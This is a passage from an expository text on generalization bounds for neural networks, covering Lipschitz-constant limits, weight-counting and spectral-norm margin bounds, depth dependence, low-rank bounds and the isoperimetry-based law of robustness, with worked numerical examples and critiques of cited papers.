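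Huang, Zuev and colleagues (2026) make a similar substitution in *Upper Generalization Bounds for Neural Oscillators*. A neural oscillator uses one network to drive a differential equation and another to read out its solution, for example to predict how a building moves in an earthquake. The paper's bound on the gap falls like $N^{-1/2}$ and grows with the Lipschitz constants of the two networks, which suggests penalising those constants. In training, however, Huang and colleagues penalised the sum of the absolute values of all weights and biases.

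On their simulated earthquake data, the penalty clearly reduced the error with 100 or 200 training samples. From 400 to 3,200 samples, the error fell at about the predicted rate. Since the penalty also pushes many weights to zero, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a smaller Lipschitz constant.

### Limiting L through the learning rate

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can also limit L. Sung, Kratsios and Forman (2025), in *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints*, study networks with one hidden layer of $p$ units. They cap the learning rate at each step by a decreasing schedule divided by an upper limit on the size of the gradient. The total distance that the weights can travel is then bounded, however long training lasts. At random initialisation, each of the two weight matrices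 has a norm of order $\sqrt p$ when $p \ge d$. Adding the distance travelled and multiplying the two norms gives, with high probability,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le L_\sigma\Big(c\sqrt p + \frac{2G}{N}\Big)^2,$$

where $L_\sigma$ is the activation's constant, $c$ depends on the initialisation and $G$ is the total of the schedule.

This limit is known before training, so it can be used directly in the guarantee. But it grows in proportion to the width $p$, and so does the resulting bound on the gap, which is of order $p\,N^{-1/d}$. With $p = 200$ hidden units, $d = 3$ inputs and $N = 60{,}000$ samples, $p\,N^{-1/d}$ is about 5, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. Sung and colleagues nevertheless describe the statistical behaviour of these networks as independent of overparameterisation.

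The paper's experiments use a single input variable. Networks trained with a decaying learning rate predicted about as well as those trained with a constant one. The paper is inconsistent about how the decay affects L. The abstract describes similar regularity with both schedules, but the results section reports a significantly smaller L with decay.

### When L is known only after training

Most networks have no built-in limit on their Lipschitz constant $L$, so we get a bound on it only after training. The grid of guarantees for $L = 1, 2, 4, \dots$, with $\delta$ split among them, covers this case too.

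In the sharper bounds based on Rademacher complexity, $\delta$ appears only in the term $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2N)}$, so the effect of choosing L late is easy to isolate. For 60,000 samples and $\delta = 0.05$, this term is 0.005 if L is fixed in advance, 0.009 for a network that needs $L = 1{,}024$, and only 0.022 for a network with a product bound of $10^{23}$. Choosing L late therefore loosens the bound very little, and the guarantee for the last network is vacuous only because L itself is so large.

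Rounding up to a power of two can nearly double L, but rounding up on a grid where each value is 1.1 times the previous one raises it by at most 10%. If the $k$-th guarantee gets failure probability $\delta/(k(k+1))$, the probabilities still add up to $\delta$. With this grid, the term for $L = 1{,}024$ is 0.010 instead of 0.009. The grid can also start below 1, which matters if the units of the input make L small.

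### What a smaller L costs

A smaller L reduces the slack but can increase the training error. Suppose a tenth of the samples are at 0.50 with label 0 and another tenth at 0.51 with label 1. The rest are below 0.4 or above 0.6 and have label 1/2. A function with Lipschitz constant L can differ by at most $0.01L$ between the two close inputs, so under the absolute loss its errors there add up to at least $1 - 0.01L$. For L up to 100, the lowest possible training error is therefore

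$$0.1\,(1 - 0.01L).$$

The table adds the one-dimensional slack from the single-list bound, with $\delta = 0.05$ and L fixed in advance.

| L | Lowest training error | Guarantee, N = 10,000 | Guarantee, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

With 10,000 samples, the flattest function has the best guarantee, even though it hardly distinguishes the two close inputs. With a million samples, raising L to 100 and fitting every label gives a better guarantee.

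In standard image datasets, differently labelled images are far enough apart that a fairly small L is enough to fit every training label. Finlay and colleagues represent each label as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and measure the distance between outputs by the largest difference in any coordinate. The smallest L that fits the labels is then one divided by the distance between the closest two differently labelled images. This value, the label sharpness, is 0.417 for MNIST, 0.364 for CIFAR-10 and, with duplicate images removed, 1.245 for CIFAR-100.

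For pixels between 0 and 1, the domain of MNIST has diameter $B = 28$, so even these small values make $LB$ about 12. With $m = 13$ and 60,000 images, $LB\,N^{-1/m}$ is about 5, so the guarantee is vacuous even for the flattest function that fits the data.

Kuang and colleagues measured the trade-off by training networks on MNIST under different upper limits on L. The table gives the training cross-entropy for three of their designs: residual layers with a built-in limit, ReLU layers with a penalty on the product bound, and layers with the same penalty but an activation that replaces each number $z$ with the pair $(\cos z, \sin z)$, up to a learned scale. A small change in $z$ always moves this pair by the same distance, so no unit ever stops responding to its input.

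| Limit on L | Residual layers | ReLU with penalty | Cosine and sine with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ | $5.5\times10^{-4}$ |
| 21.5 | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ | $8.4\times10^{-5}$ | $9.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| 46.4 | $3.6\times10^{-6}$ | $9.3\times10^{-7}$ | $2.1\times10^{-7}$ |
| 100 | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | $8.4\times10^{-9}$ |

The loss fell by a factor of at least 1,000 in every column, but test accuracy stayed between 98.05% and 98.79% for every design and limit. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct output moves further ahead of the others, so much of the improvement may come from larger outputs that rarely change the predicted class. The loss also depends on the design. At a limit of 10, the penalised ReLU network's loss was about ten times that of the residual network.

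Limiting the product bound can cost much more than limiting L itself. Maiale and colleagues consider networks of depth $D$ whose layer norms multiply to at most $K$, measuring each norm by the largest row sum of absolute weights. They ask how well such networks can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1 on the unit cube. The Rademacher complexity of the networks is at most of order $K\sqrt{D/N}$, but that of the Lipschitz functions is of order $N^{-1/d}$ for $d \ge 3$. If every Lipschitz function is within $\varepsilon$ of some network, the two complexities can differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so $N^{-1/d}$ is at most of order $\varepsilon + K\sqrt{D/N}$. This holds for every $N$, and choosing $N$ of order $\varepsilon^{-d}$ gives

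$$K^2 D \gtrsim \varepsilon^{-(d-2)}.$$

For ten inputs, ten layers and an error of 0.1, $K$ must be at least about 3,000, ignoring constants. The true Lipschitz constant L does not have to grow this way. Sung and colleagues cite a proof by Hong and Kratsios that networks with Lipschitz constant at most L can approximate every function on the unit cube whose Lipschitz constant is at most L. A network can therefore have a Lipschitz constant no larger than its target's and still have a product bound in the thousands.

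## Bounds built from a network's weights

The functions that keep the slack of the Lipschitz class at $N^{-1/d}$ have a separate dip at every training input, and a network with few weights cannot produce that many dips. Bounds that depend on the number or size of the weights can exclude such functions. Their slack falls like $N^{-1/2}$ whatever the input dimension, but grows with the number or size of the weights.

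### Counting the weights

Instead of covering functions, we can cover the weights. Suppose a network has $p$ weights, including biases, all between −1 and 1, and that changing each of them by at most $\eta$ changes the output by at most $\Lambda\eta$ at every input in the unit cube. Rounding each weight to a grid with spacing $2\varepsilon/\Lambda$ moves it by at most $\varepsilon/\Lambda$, so the output moves by at most $\varepsilon$. Each weight then has about $\Lambda/\varepsilon$ possible values, which gives $\log M = p\log(\Lambda/\varepsilon)$. For a loss with $K = 1$, the single-list bound becomes

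$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + 2\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{p\log(\Lambda/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt N$, the slack is of order $\sqrt{p\log(\Lambda\sqrt N)/N}$. The input dimension affects $p$ and $\Lambda$, but not the exponent of $N$.

A network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units has $p = 1{,}201$ and $\Lambda = 2{,}222$. If we clip its outputs between 0 and 1 and use the absolute loss with $\delta = 0.05$, the slack is 0.37 for 60,000 samples and 0.1 for about 900,000. The Lipschitz class with $L = 1$ needs $4\times10^{17}$ samples for a slack of 0.1, even when we cover it at every scale. The bound from counting weights also requires no limit on $L$, and the networks in this example can have Lipschitz constants of up to 316.

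Petersen and Zech prove a version for networks with $D$ hidden layers. If no weight exceeds $B \ge 1$ in size and no layer is wider than $w$, the slack for 1-Lipschitz activations is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,\big[\log(p\sqrt N) + D\log(2Bw)\big]}{N}}.$$

The weakness of these bounds is the factor $p$. With 1,000 hidden units instead of 100, the network above has 12,001 weights, and the slack for 60,000 samples is above 1. Practical networks are far larger relative to their data. Every well-known ImageNet classifier that Petersen and Zech compare has more weights than the 1.2 million training images, and the largest has about a thousand times as many.

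Better counting cannot solve this problem. The VC dimension $k$ of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For some distribution, the largest gap in the class exceeds $\sqrt{k/(1280N)}$ with probability at least 1/64. If an architecture can fit every labelling of some $N$ points, then $k$ is at least $N$ and this lower bound is at least about 0.028. It stays there as $N$ increases if the architecture grows enough to keep fitting every labelling. A bound that holds for every distribution and uses only the architecture therefore cannot explain why such networks generalise.

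### The smaller of two bounds

A network with $L \le 1$ belongs to both the class of networks of its size and the Lipschitz class. If we split $\delta$ between the two guarantees, both hold at once and we can use the smaller slack. Petersen and Zech combine the bounds this way to study very large networks. The table shows the result for three inputs, one hidden layer, $L = 1$ and 60,000 samples. The single-list slack for the Lipschitz class is then 0.41.

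| Hidden units | Weights | Slack from counting weights | Smaller slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 501 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 5,001 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 50,001 | above 1 | 0.41 |

The slack stops growing beyond about 290 hidden units, while the training error can keep falling. Their sum can therefore fall, rise and fall again as the network grows. Test errors sometimes follow the same pattern, called double descent, and peak near the size at which the model can first fit every training sample.

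Petersen and Zech illustrate double descent by fitting 18 points on a smooth curve with a weighted sum of $n$ fixed random functions. When several choices of weights fit equally well, they take the smallest. With 15 functions, the fit is good. With 18, only one choice of weights fits the points exactly, and the resulting function oscillates strongly between them. With 40, many choices fit exactly, and the one with the smallest weights gives a function close to the curve. The size of the weights also peaks at 18. Adding more functions cannot increase their size, because giving the new functions weight zero recovers the earlier exact fit.

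The theorem explains the final descent better than the peak. It assumes one limit on $L$ for networks of every size, but the oscillating fit at 18 functions is very steep. Petersen and Zech acknowledge that their bound is probably too optimistic near that point.

Their argument for a common limit on $L$ also has a gap. If no entry of a $w$ by $w$ matrix exceeds $c/w$ in size, its spectral norm is at most $c$, so this limit on $L$ does not depend on the width. They support the assumption about the entries by noting that standard initialisation uses random weights with variance proportional to $1/w$. But a typical weight then has size about $1/\sqrt w$, which exceeds $c/w$ when $w$ is large, and a matrix with entries of that size can have a spectral norm as large as $\sqrt w$. At initialisation the norm is only about 2 because entries with random signs largely cancel, but training need not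 preserve this cancellation.

The slack stops growing at a level that also depends on the input dimension. For ten-dimensional inputs, this level is above 1 even with a million samples, so the comparison gives no guarantee for large networks on such data.

### A bound with margins

A bound for large networks in high dimensions has to use more information about the weights than their number. The best-known example concerns classifiers with one output per class. The margin of an example $(x, y)$ is the output for the correct class minus the largest of the others,

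$$f(x)_y - \max_{j\ne y} f(x)_j.$$

The margin is positive when the classifier is right, and a larger margin makes the decision harder to change. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, added random noise to CIFAR-10 images. The noise changed the predicted class for 5.86% of the 100 images with the lowest margins, but for only 0.04% of images with high margins.

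Their theorem applies to networks without biases, with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_D$ and activations that map zero to zero and have Lipschitz constants $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_D$. It also involves reference matrices $M_1, \dots, M_D$, which we must fix before seeing the data and which can all be zero. Let $\|A\|_{2,1}$ be the sum of the lengths of the rows of $A$. The spectral complexity of the network is

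$$S = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^D \rho_i\|W_i\|\Big)\left(\sum_{i=1}^D \Big(\frac{\|W_i - M_i\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every such network and every $\gamma > 0$ satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{wrong class}] \le \hat R_\gamma(f) + \tilde O\left(\frac{b\,S}{\gamma\sqrt N}\log w + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right).$$

Here $\hat R_\gamma(f)$ is the share of training examples whose margin is at most $\gamma$, $b$ is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs, $w$ is the largest width, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and further logarithmic factors.

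The first factor of $S$ is the product bound on the Lipschitz constant. As with the ramp loss, scaling the outputs and $\gamma$ together does not improve the bound when the reference matrices are zero.

The second factor measures how many directions the layers use. With $M_i = 0$, the ratio for a layer is 1 if its matrix has only one non-zero row, and $w$ if it is a $w$ by $w$ orthogonal matrix. If all $D$ layers have the same ratio $r$, the factor is $D^{3/2}r$.

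The bound is vacuous, for example, for a network with 100-dimensional inputs of length $b$, 100 classes and three orthogonal layers with ReLU, even though its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The Lipschitz factor is 1 and the norm factor is $3^{3/2}\times100$, or about 520. A 1-Lipschitz network without biases cannot have a margin above $\sqrt2\,b$, so with 60,000 samples $bS/(\gamma\sqrt N)$ is at least 1.5.

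### Covering one layer at a time

The proof only has to approximate the network's outputs on the training sample, and it starts with a single layer. Let $a$ be a limit on the sum of the row lengths of the layer's matrix, and let $b$ be the root-mean-square length of the layer's inputs. We can write the matrix as a weighted average of simple matrices, each with one non-zero entry. If we draw $k$ of these at random, in proportion to their weights, and average them, the layer's outputs on the sample change by about $ab/\sqrt k$. An accuracy of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes $k = (ab/\varepsilon)^2$ draws. Each draw has at most $2w^2$ possible results, one for each position and sign, so

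$$\log M \le \Big(\frac{ab}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2\log(2w^2).$$

Next, Bartlett and colleagues replace the layers one by one. Let $E_i$ be the error in the inputs to layer $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ the new error from approximating its matrix. Then

$$E_{i+1} \le \rho_i\big(\|W_i\|\,E_i + \varepsilon_i\big).$$

The spectral norms of later layers thus multiply the error made in an earlier one, and this is why their product appears in the theorem. The numbers of candidates for the layers also multiply, so their logarithms add up. Layers whose matrices are expensive to approximate should get a larger share of the total error. The best division produces the exponents 2/3 and 3/2, and the whole network has

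$$\log M \le \Big(\frac{b\,S}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2\log(2w^2).$$

Chaining converts this into a Rademacher complexity of order $bS/\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors. The factor $1/\gamma$ comes from the ramp loss with margin $\gamma$.

### Why the Lipschitz constant alone does not give this rate

The logarithm of the covering number grows like $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for these networks and like $\varepsilon^{-d}$ for the Lipschitz class. Chaining then gives a slack of order $N^{-1/2}$ for the networks and, when $d \ge 3$, of order $N^{-1/d}$ for the Lipschitz class. The faster rate therefore comes from the limits on the weight norms. A small Lipschitz constant alone cannot guarantee it, because for $d \ge 3$ the Lipschitz class contains functions with a gap of order $L\,N^{-1/d}$.

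A large enough network can approximate those functions too. For the bound to hold, such a network must have $S$ at least of order $L\,N^{1/2-1/d}$, which is about $80L$ in ten dimensions with 60,000 samples. The network's Lipschitz constant stays near $L$, so the increase must come from a loose product bound, the norm factor, or both.

Limiting the spectral norms is also not enough. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, prove that networks of width $w$ with limits only on their spectral norms can have a Rademacher complexity of at least order

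$$b\,\prod_i\|W_i\|\,\sqrt{\frac wN}.$$

For a fixed width, the bound falls like $N^{-1/2}$, the same rate that counting weights gives. If the width grows in proportion to the sample, the bound doesn't fall. A bound that holds for every width must therefore also limit how much each matrix stretches directions other than the one it stretches most.

### True and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues tested whether spectral complexity reflects the difficulty of a task. They trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones. They used no weight decay or other regularisation, and kept the same learning rate throughout. A network that fits random labels perfectly has a large gap between test and training error.

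The product of the spectral norms was closely correlated with this gap, but it kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing it by the margins removed the growth, since the margins were increasing too.

The unnormalised margins had similar distributions for true and random labels. After Bartlett and colleagues divided each margin by $bS/\sqrt N$, the network trained on random labels had clearly smaller values. With true labels, normalised margins were larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, which fits with MNIST being the easier task. Varying the strength of weight decay had little effect on either the normalised margins or generalisation.

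Networks trained on CIFAR-100 with true labels had about the same normalised margins as networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the high test error on CIFAR-100, but the comparison is harder to interpret because only true labels can teach a network anything that helps it classify new images.

The experiment is evidence about how the bound ranks tasks but not about its size, because the plots rescale the Lipschitz curves to compare them with the gap, and the normalised margins leave out the theorem's constants and logarithms. Bartlett and colleagues deliberately compare distributions of margins instead of computing one number from the bound. They leave open why the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, should find networks with large margins.

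### Dependence on depth

When the reference matrices are zero, each ratio in the norm factor is at least 1, so the factor is at least $D^{3/2}$. The slack is then at least of order $\sqrt{D^3/N}$ multiplied by both the Lipschitz factor and $b/\gamma$. With 60,000 samples, $\sqrt{D^3/N}$ reaches 1 at about 39 layers.

Golowich and colleagues reduce the dependence on depth by measuring layers with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Earlier proofs bounded the Rademacher complexity by removing one layer at a time. Each step multiplied the complexity of the remaining network by $2\|W_i\|_F$, where the 2 came from removing the activation, so the final bound for a network of depth $D$ contained a factor of $2^D$.

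Golowich and colleagues perform the same steps inside an exponential and take the logarithm at the end. Let $F$ be the product of the Frobenius norms. The factors of 2 now contribute only the first term of

$$\frac1\lambda\log\Big(2^D e^{\lambda^2F^2b^2N/2}\Big) = \frac{D\log2}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda F^2b^2N}{2}.$$

Choosing the best $\lambda$ and dividing by $N$ gives a complexity of order $Fb\sqrt{D/N}$. The exponential factor $2^D$ has become $\sqrt D$.

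Whether this improves on spectral complexity depends on the weights. The table compares the factors that multiply $b/\sqrt N$ in the three bounds, without constants or logarithms. All layers have width 100 and spectral norm 1, and the reference matrices are zero.

| Layers | $2^D F$ | $\sqrt D\,F$ | Spectral complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, orthogonal | 8,000 | 1,700 | 520 |
| 20, orthogonal | $10^{26}$ | $4\times10^{20}$ | 8,900 |
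| 3, one non-zero row each | 8 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| 20, one non-zero row each | $10^6$ | 4.5 | 89 |

An orthogonal matrix of width 100 has Frobenius norm 10, so $F$ grows tenfold with every such layer, while the product of the spectral norms stays at 1. The bound of Golowich and colleagues is better when each matrix has only one large singular value.

Ideally, a bound would not depend on depth for some networks. We can add any number of layers, each with a single weight of 1, to the network $\mathrm{relu}(v\cdot x)$ without changing its output, because $\mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(z)) = \mathrm{relu}(z)$. Golowich and colleagues prove a second bound that removes the explicit dependence on depth by replacing $\sqrt{D/N}$ with roughly $N^{-1/4}$. For 60,000 samples, it is smaller than the first bound only if $D$ exceeds about 245 times a logarithm of the norms. It also requires $F$ to stay bounded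 as layers are added, which they describe as quite restrictive in practice. For example, $F$ is $2^D$ if each layer has a Frobenius norm of 2.

### Compositions of simpler functions

A deep network can also learn a target more easily than the input dimension suggests if the target breaks into simpler steps. Suppose the label depends only on an input's distance from the origin. The first step, $g(x) = \|x\|^2$, is smooth and reduces each input to one number. The second step, $h$, can be quite irregular and still easy to learn, because it has only one input.

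Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024), in *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, analyse networks $f = f_D\circ\dots\circ f_1$ in which each $f_i$ is itself a network with one hidden layer. To measure the size of $f_i$, multiply the lengths of the incoming and outgoing weight vectors of each hidden unit, counting the bias as an incoming weight, and add up the products. The smallest total among all ways of writing the function is its $F_1$-norm. It does not depend on the width. With $d_i$ outputs from $f_i$ and $d_0$ inputs to the network, the complexity is

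$$C = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^D \mathrm{Lip}(f_i)\Big)\sum_{i=1}^D\frac{\|f_i\|_{F_1}}{\mathrm{Lip}(f_i)}\sqrt{d_i+d_{i-1}}.$$

If the training error is small enough, the expected squared error is at most of order $C/\sqrt N$.

The formula resembles spectral complexity, but it uses the true Lipschitz constants of the subnetworks instead of product bounds, which can be much larger. The sum also grows in proportion to $D$ instead of $D^{3/2}$. For ordinary networks, the bound requires matrices of limited rank, so Jacot and colleagues do not call it a strict improvement on the bound of Bartlett and colleagues.

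In one of their test cases, $g$ maps 15 inputs to 3 numbers and is eight times differentiable, and $h$ maps those to 20 outputs and is twice differentiable. Treating the composition as a single twice-differentiable function of 15 inputs gives a squared error that falls like $N^{-0.21}$. Their theorem for compositions improves this to $N^{-0.40}$, so halving the error takes about 6 times as many samples instead of 27 times as many.

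The theorem assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that training finds the exact minimum of the training error plus a penalty proportional to $C$. Finding such a minimum is hard in general. In the experiments, Jacot and colleagues used ordinary weight decay and trained 12-layer networks on 100 to 50,000 samples. Their bound was about $10^7$ times too large, but it fell at roughly the same rate as the test error.

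They also compared how several bounds changed as the sample size $N$ grew, leaving out constant factors. When $g$ and $h$ were both only twice differentiable, the bound with Lipschitz constants seemed to be the only one that fell. The version with spectral norms rose, as did all the earlier bounds. A bound can rise with $N$ if fitting more samples makes the weight norms grow faster than $\sqrt N$, an effect that Nagarajan and Kolter had already reported for other uniform bounds.

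This is weak evidence for using Lipschitz constants. Jacot and colleagues estimated them by taking the largest value at 100 random points, which gives only a lower limit, so the plotted curve may lie below the true bound. The theorem's exponents for this case are also nearly equal, 0.18 with Lipschitz constants and 0.17 with spectral norms, and neither implies a rise. Jacot and colleagues say the curves are too noisy for a confident conclusion.

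### Closeness to initialisation and simpler weights

The reference matrices in spectral complexity become useful when we set them to the initial weights, which do not depend on the data. The norm factor then measures how far the weights moved during training instead of how large they are. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) cites the observation that this distance is much smaller than the norm of the weights in networks trained by gradient descent.

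A layer of width 1,000 with random initial weights of variance 1/1,000 has rows of length about 1 and a spectral norm of about 2, so with $M_i = 0$ its ratio in the norm factor is about 500. If training changes the matrix by a total of 1 in Frobenius norm and leaves its spectral norm near 2, using the initial weights as the reference $M_i$ reduces the ratio to about 16 when the change is spread evenly over all the rows, and to about 1.6 when it affects only ten of them. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, note that the older bounds improve in this way when networks stay close to initialisation, especially if training updates few weights. The product of the spectral norms does not improve, however, and with 20 such layers it is still about a million.

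*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) deals with this product for networks whose weights stay within a fixed distance of their initial values during gradient descent. Earlier bounds on the Lipschitz constants of such networks grew exponentially with depth. The paper's bound on their Rademacher complexity does not depend explicitly on depth.

The main result of Ledent and colleagues uses a different kind of simplicity. Trained weight matrices often have approximately low rank, meaning they stretch vectors substantially in only a few directions. A $w$ by $w$ matrix of rank $r$ takes about $2wr$ numbers to specify instead of $w^2$, and their bound requires on the order of $wrD^2$ samples, up to logarithms. Three layers of width 1,000 have three million weights, and multiplying this count by the depth gives nine million. If each matrix has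 rank 10, the same calculation with $2wr$ numbers per matrix gives 180,000.

For matrices that have low rank only approximately, the bound replaces the rank with a sum of powers of the stretch factors. When the exponent is near 0, this sum roughly counts the non-zero factors, and raising the exponent makes their size matter more. The bound holds for all the exponents, so we can choose the best one for each layer after training. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) applies the same method to the individual weights. In the extreme case where the sum counts the non-zero weights, the bound grows with the square root of their number.

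Measurements on the training data can also tighten these bounds. Ledent and colleagues extend their results by replacing the norms of the earlier layers with the largest values that reach each layer. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs an example in which, as a parameter $t$ grows, a bound based on the learned features shrinks roughly like $e^{-2t}$, and the spectral bound only like $e^{-t}$. The example compares two upper bounds and does not show how large the generalisation gap is.

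## Why fitting noise raises the Lipschitz constant

A guarantee for the Lipschitz class is useful only if a network has both a small training error and a small L. These aims conflict when the labels are noisy, because a network whose training error is below the noise level has a large generalisation gap, and a large gap requires a large L.

### Training error below the noise level

If each label is $f^*(x)$ plus noise with average variance $\sigma^2$, then $f^*$ has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$, the lowest of any predictor. A network with a training error of $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$ therefore has a generalisation gap of at least $\varepsilon$.

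Suppose that labels and predictions lie between −1 and 1. The loss then lies between 0 and 4 and has $K = 4$. For $d \ge 3$ the Rademacher complexity of the Lipschitz class is at most $C L N^{-1/d}$, where $C$ depends on the domain, so the uniform bound gives

$$\varepsilon \le 8C\,L\,N^{-1/d} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For large N, L must therefore be at least of order $\varepsilon N^{1/d}$. We only need the uniform bound for one class, with L just below this value. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no function in that class fits the sample this well, so any function that does has a larger Lipschitz constant.

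Wu and colleagues prove this for every distribution on the unit ball and every network architecture. Their constants are so large that, in three dimensions with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the theorem implies $L > 1$ only once $N$ reaches nearly 40 billion.

Fitting noise exactly can require an L much larger than $N^{1/d}$. If 60,000 samples are drawn uniformly from the three-dimensional unit cube and each is labelled −1 or +1 at random, the closest pair with opposite labels is typically about 0.0006 apart. An exact fit then needs an L of about 3,000, whereas $N^{1/3}$ is 39. A network that only has to get its error $\varepsilon$ below the noise level can ignore the few closest pairs. Wu and colleagues show that if the samples are at least $N^{-1/d}$ apart, some function with L of at most $2N^{1/d}$ fits them all.

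The lower bound on L rises with the number of samples, because they lie closer together in the same space, and falls with the number of dimensions. For 60,000 samples, $N^{1/d}$ is 3.0 in ten dimensions and 1.01 in 784. Wu and colleagues suggest that practitioners with very large datasets might use fewer samples or pad the inputs with extra coordinates. Padding with random coordinates would move the samples apart, so a flatter function could fit the noise, but the gap would still be at least $\varepsilon$.

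For any algorithm that returns only $L$-Lipschitz functions, Wu and colleagues construct a distribution that the algorithm cannot learn from a small sample. With $L = 1$ and ten dimensions, the algorithm's expected error exceeds $\sigma^2$ by at least 0.25 on average if it has fewer than about 524,000 samples.

### Isoperimetry

In 784 dimensions, a lower bound of order $\varepsilon N^{1/d}$ barely restricts the Lipschitz constant L, and functions with a small L can fit noise. If 60,000 inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, the closest pair is typically about 1.25 apart, so a function with L of about 1.6 can fit any labels of ±1. To get a stronger lower bound, we have to limit the size of the network and make an assumption about the inputs.

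Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, assume that the input distribution satisfies *c*-isoperimetry. This means that for every bounded function with Lipschitz constant L and every $t \ge 0$,

$$P\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

The function therefore typically stays within about $L\sqrt{c/d}$ of its mean. With $d = 784$, $c = 1$ and $L = 1$, the probability that it differs from its mean by 0.2 or more is at most 3 in ten million.

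The simplest example is the first coordinate of a point on the unit sphere. It has $L = 1$ and ranges from −1 to 1. But the squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.036 in 784 dimensions.

Gaussian inputs show why the same holds for other Lipschitz functions. Let the coordinates be independent with variance $1/d$, so inputs have length about 1. To bound the variance of $f$, multiply each coordinate's variance by the average squared slope of $f$ in that coordinate, then add up the products. The squared slopes add up to at most $L^2$, so the variance of $f$ is at most $L^2/d$. Isoperimetry also makes large deviations exponentially rare.

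Uniform distributions on spheres and on cubes of diameter 1 satisfy the condition with a constant $c$ that does not grow with $d$. Distributions on some curved surfaces also satisfy it, with the surface's intrinsic dimension in place of $d$. A distribution split between two distant clusters does not, because a function can take a different value on each cluster, and the difference can be proportional to $L$ in any dimension. Bubeck and Sellke therefore also allow mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, such as one for each cluster.

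### The proof

Suppose a single function $f$, fixed in advance, has mean 0 or less. To fit coin-toss labels of ±1 exactly, it must exceed its mean by at least 1 at every sample labelled +1, which has probability at most $2e^{-d/(2cL^2)}$ per sample. About half the samples have this label, so the probability of fitting them all is roughly $e^{-Nd/(4cL^2)}$ when $d$ is much larger than $cL^2$. For a list of $M$ functions, the union bound multiplies this probability by $M$. Some function on the list can therefore plausibly fit the sample only if $L$ is at least of order $\sqrt{Nd/(c\log M)}$.

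For an approximate fit, let $z_i = y_i - f^*(x_i)$ be the noise in label $i$ and let $h = f - f^*$. The training error is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(h(x_i) - z_i\big)^2 = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h(x_i)^2 - \frac2N\sum_{i=1}^N z_i\,h(x_i) + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N z_i^2.$$

The last average is close to $\sigma^2$, and the average of $h(x_i)^2$ cannot be negative. If the training error is $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$ or less, the average of $z_i h(x_i)$ must be at least about $\varepsilon/2$. The target does not depend on the sample, so the average of $z_i f^*(x_i)$ is close to zero. The network's own outputs must therefore be correlated with the noise:

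$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N z_i\,f(x_i) \ge \frac\varepsilon4.$$

Bubeck and Sellke use $\varepsilon/4$ instead of $\varepsilon/2$ to leave room for the two approximations.

A fixed function is unlikely to have such a correlation. We can replace $f(x_i)$ by its deviation from the mean, since the noise averages out against a constant. Each product of noise and deviation then has mean zero and a size of at most about $L\sqrt{c/d}$, so the average of N of them has size $L\sqrt{c/(dN)}$. Bubeck and Sellke show that it reaches $\varepsilon/8$ with probability at most

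$$2\exp\Big(-\frac{\varepsilon^2Nd}{10^4\,c\,L^2}\Big).$$

A union bound then covers all networks with $p$ weights and Lipschitz constant at most $L$. As in the bound from counting weights, rounding the weights gives a list of $M$ networks, with $\log M$ of order $p$ up to a factor logarithmic in the size of the weights and the output's sensitivity to them. If some network on the list fits the noise, the union bound must be too weak to rule this out, so $L$ is at least of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{Nd/p}$, up to logarithms.

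When the noise is small, the products $z_i\,(f(x_i) - \mathbb{E}f)$ are smaller too. Taking this into account gives the final result: with high probability, every network in the class with a training error of $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$ or less has

$$L \gtrsim \frac\varepsilon\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. A network with about N weights may be able to fit N noisy labels, but for fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$ it needs about $Nd$ weights to do so with an L that does not grow with N or $d$.

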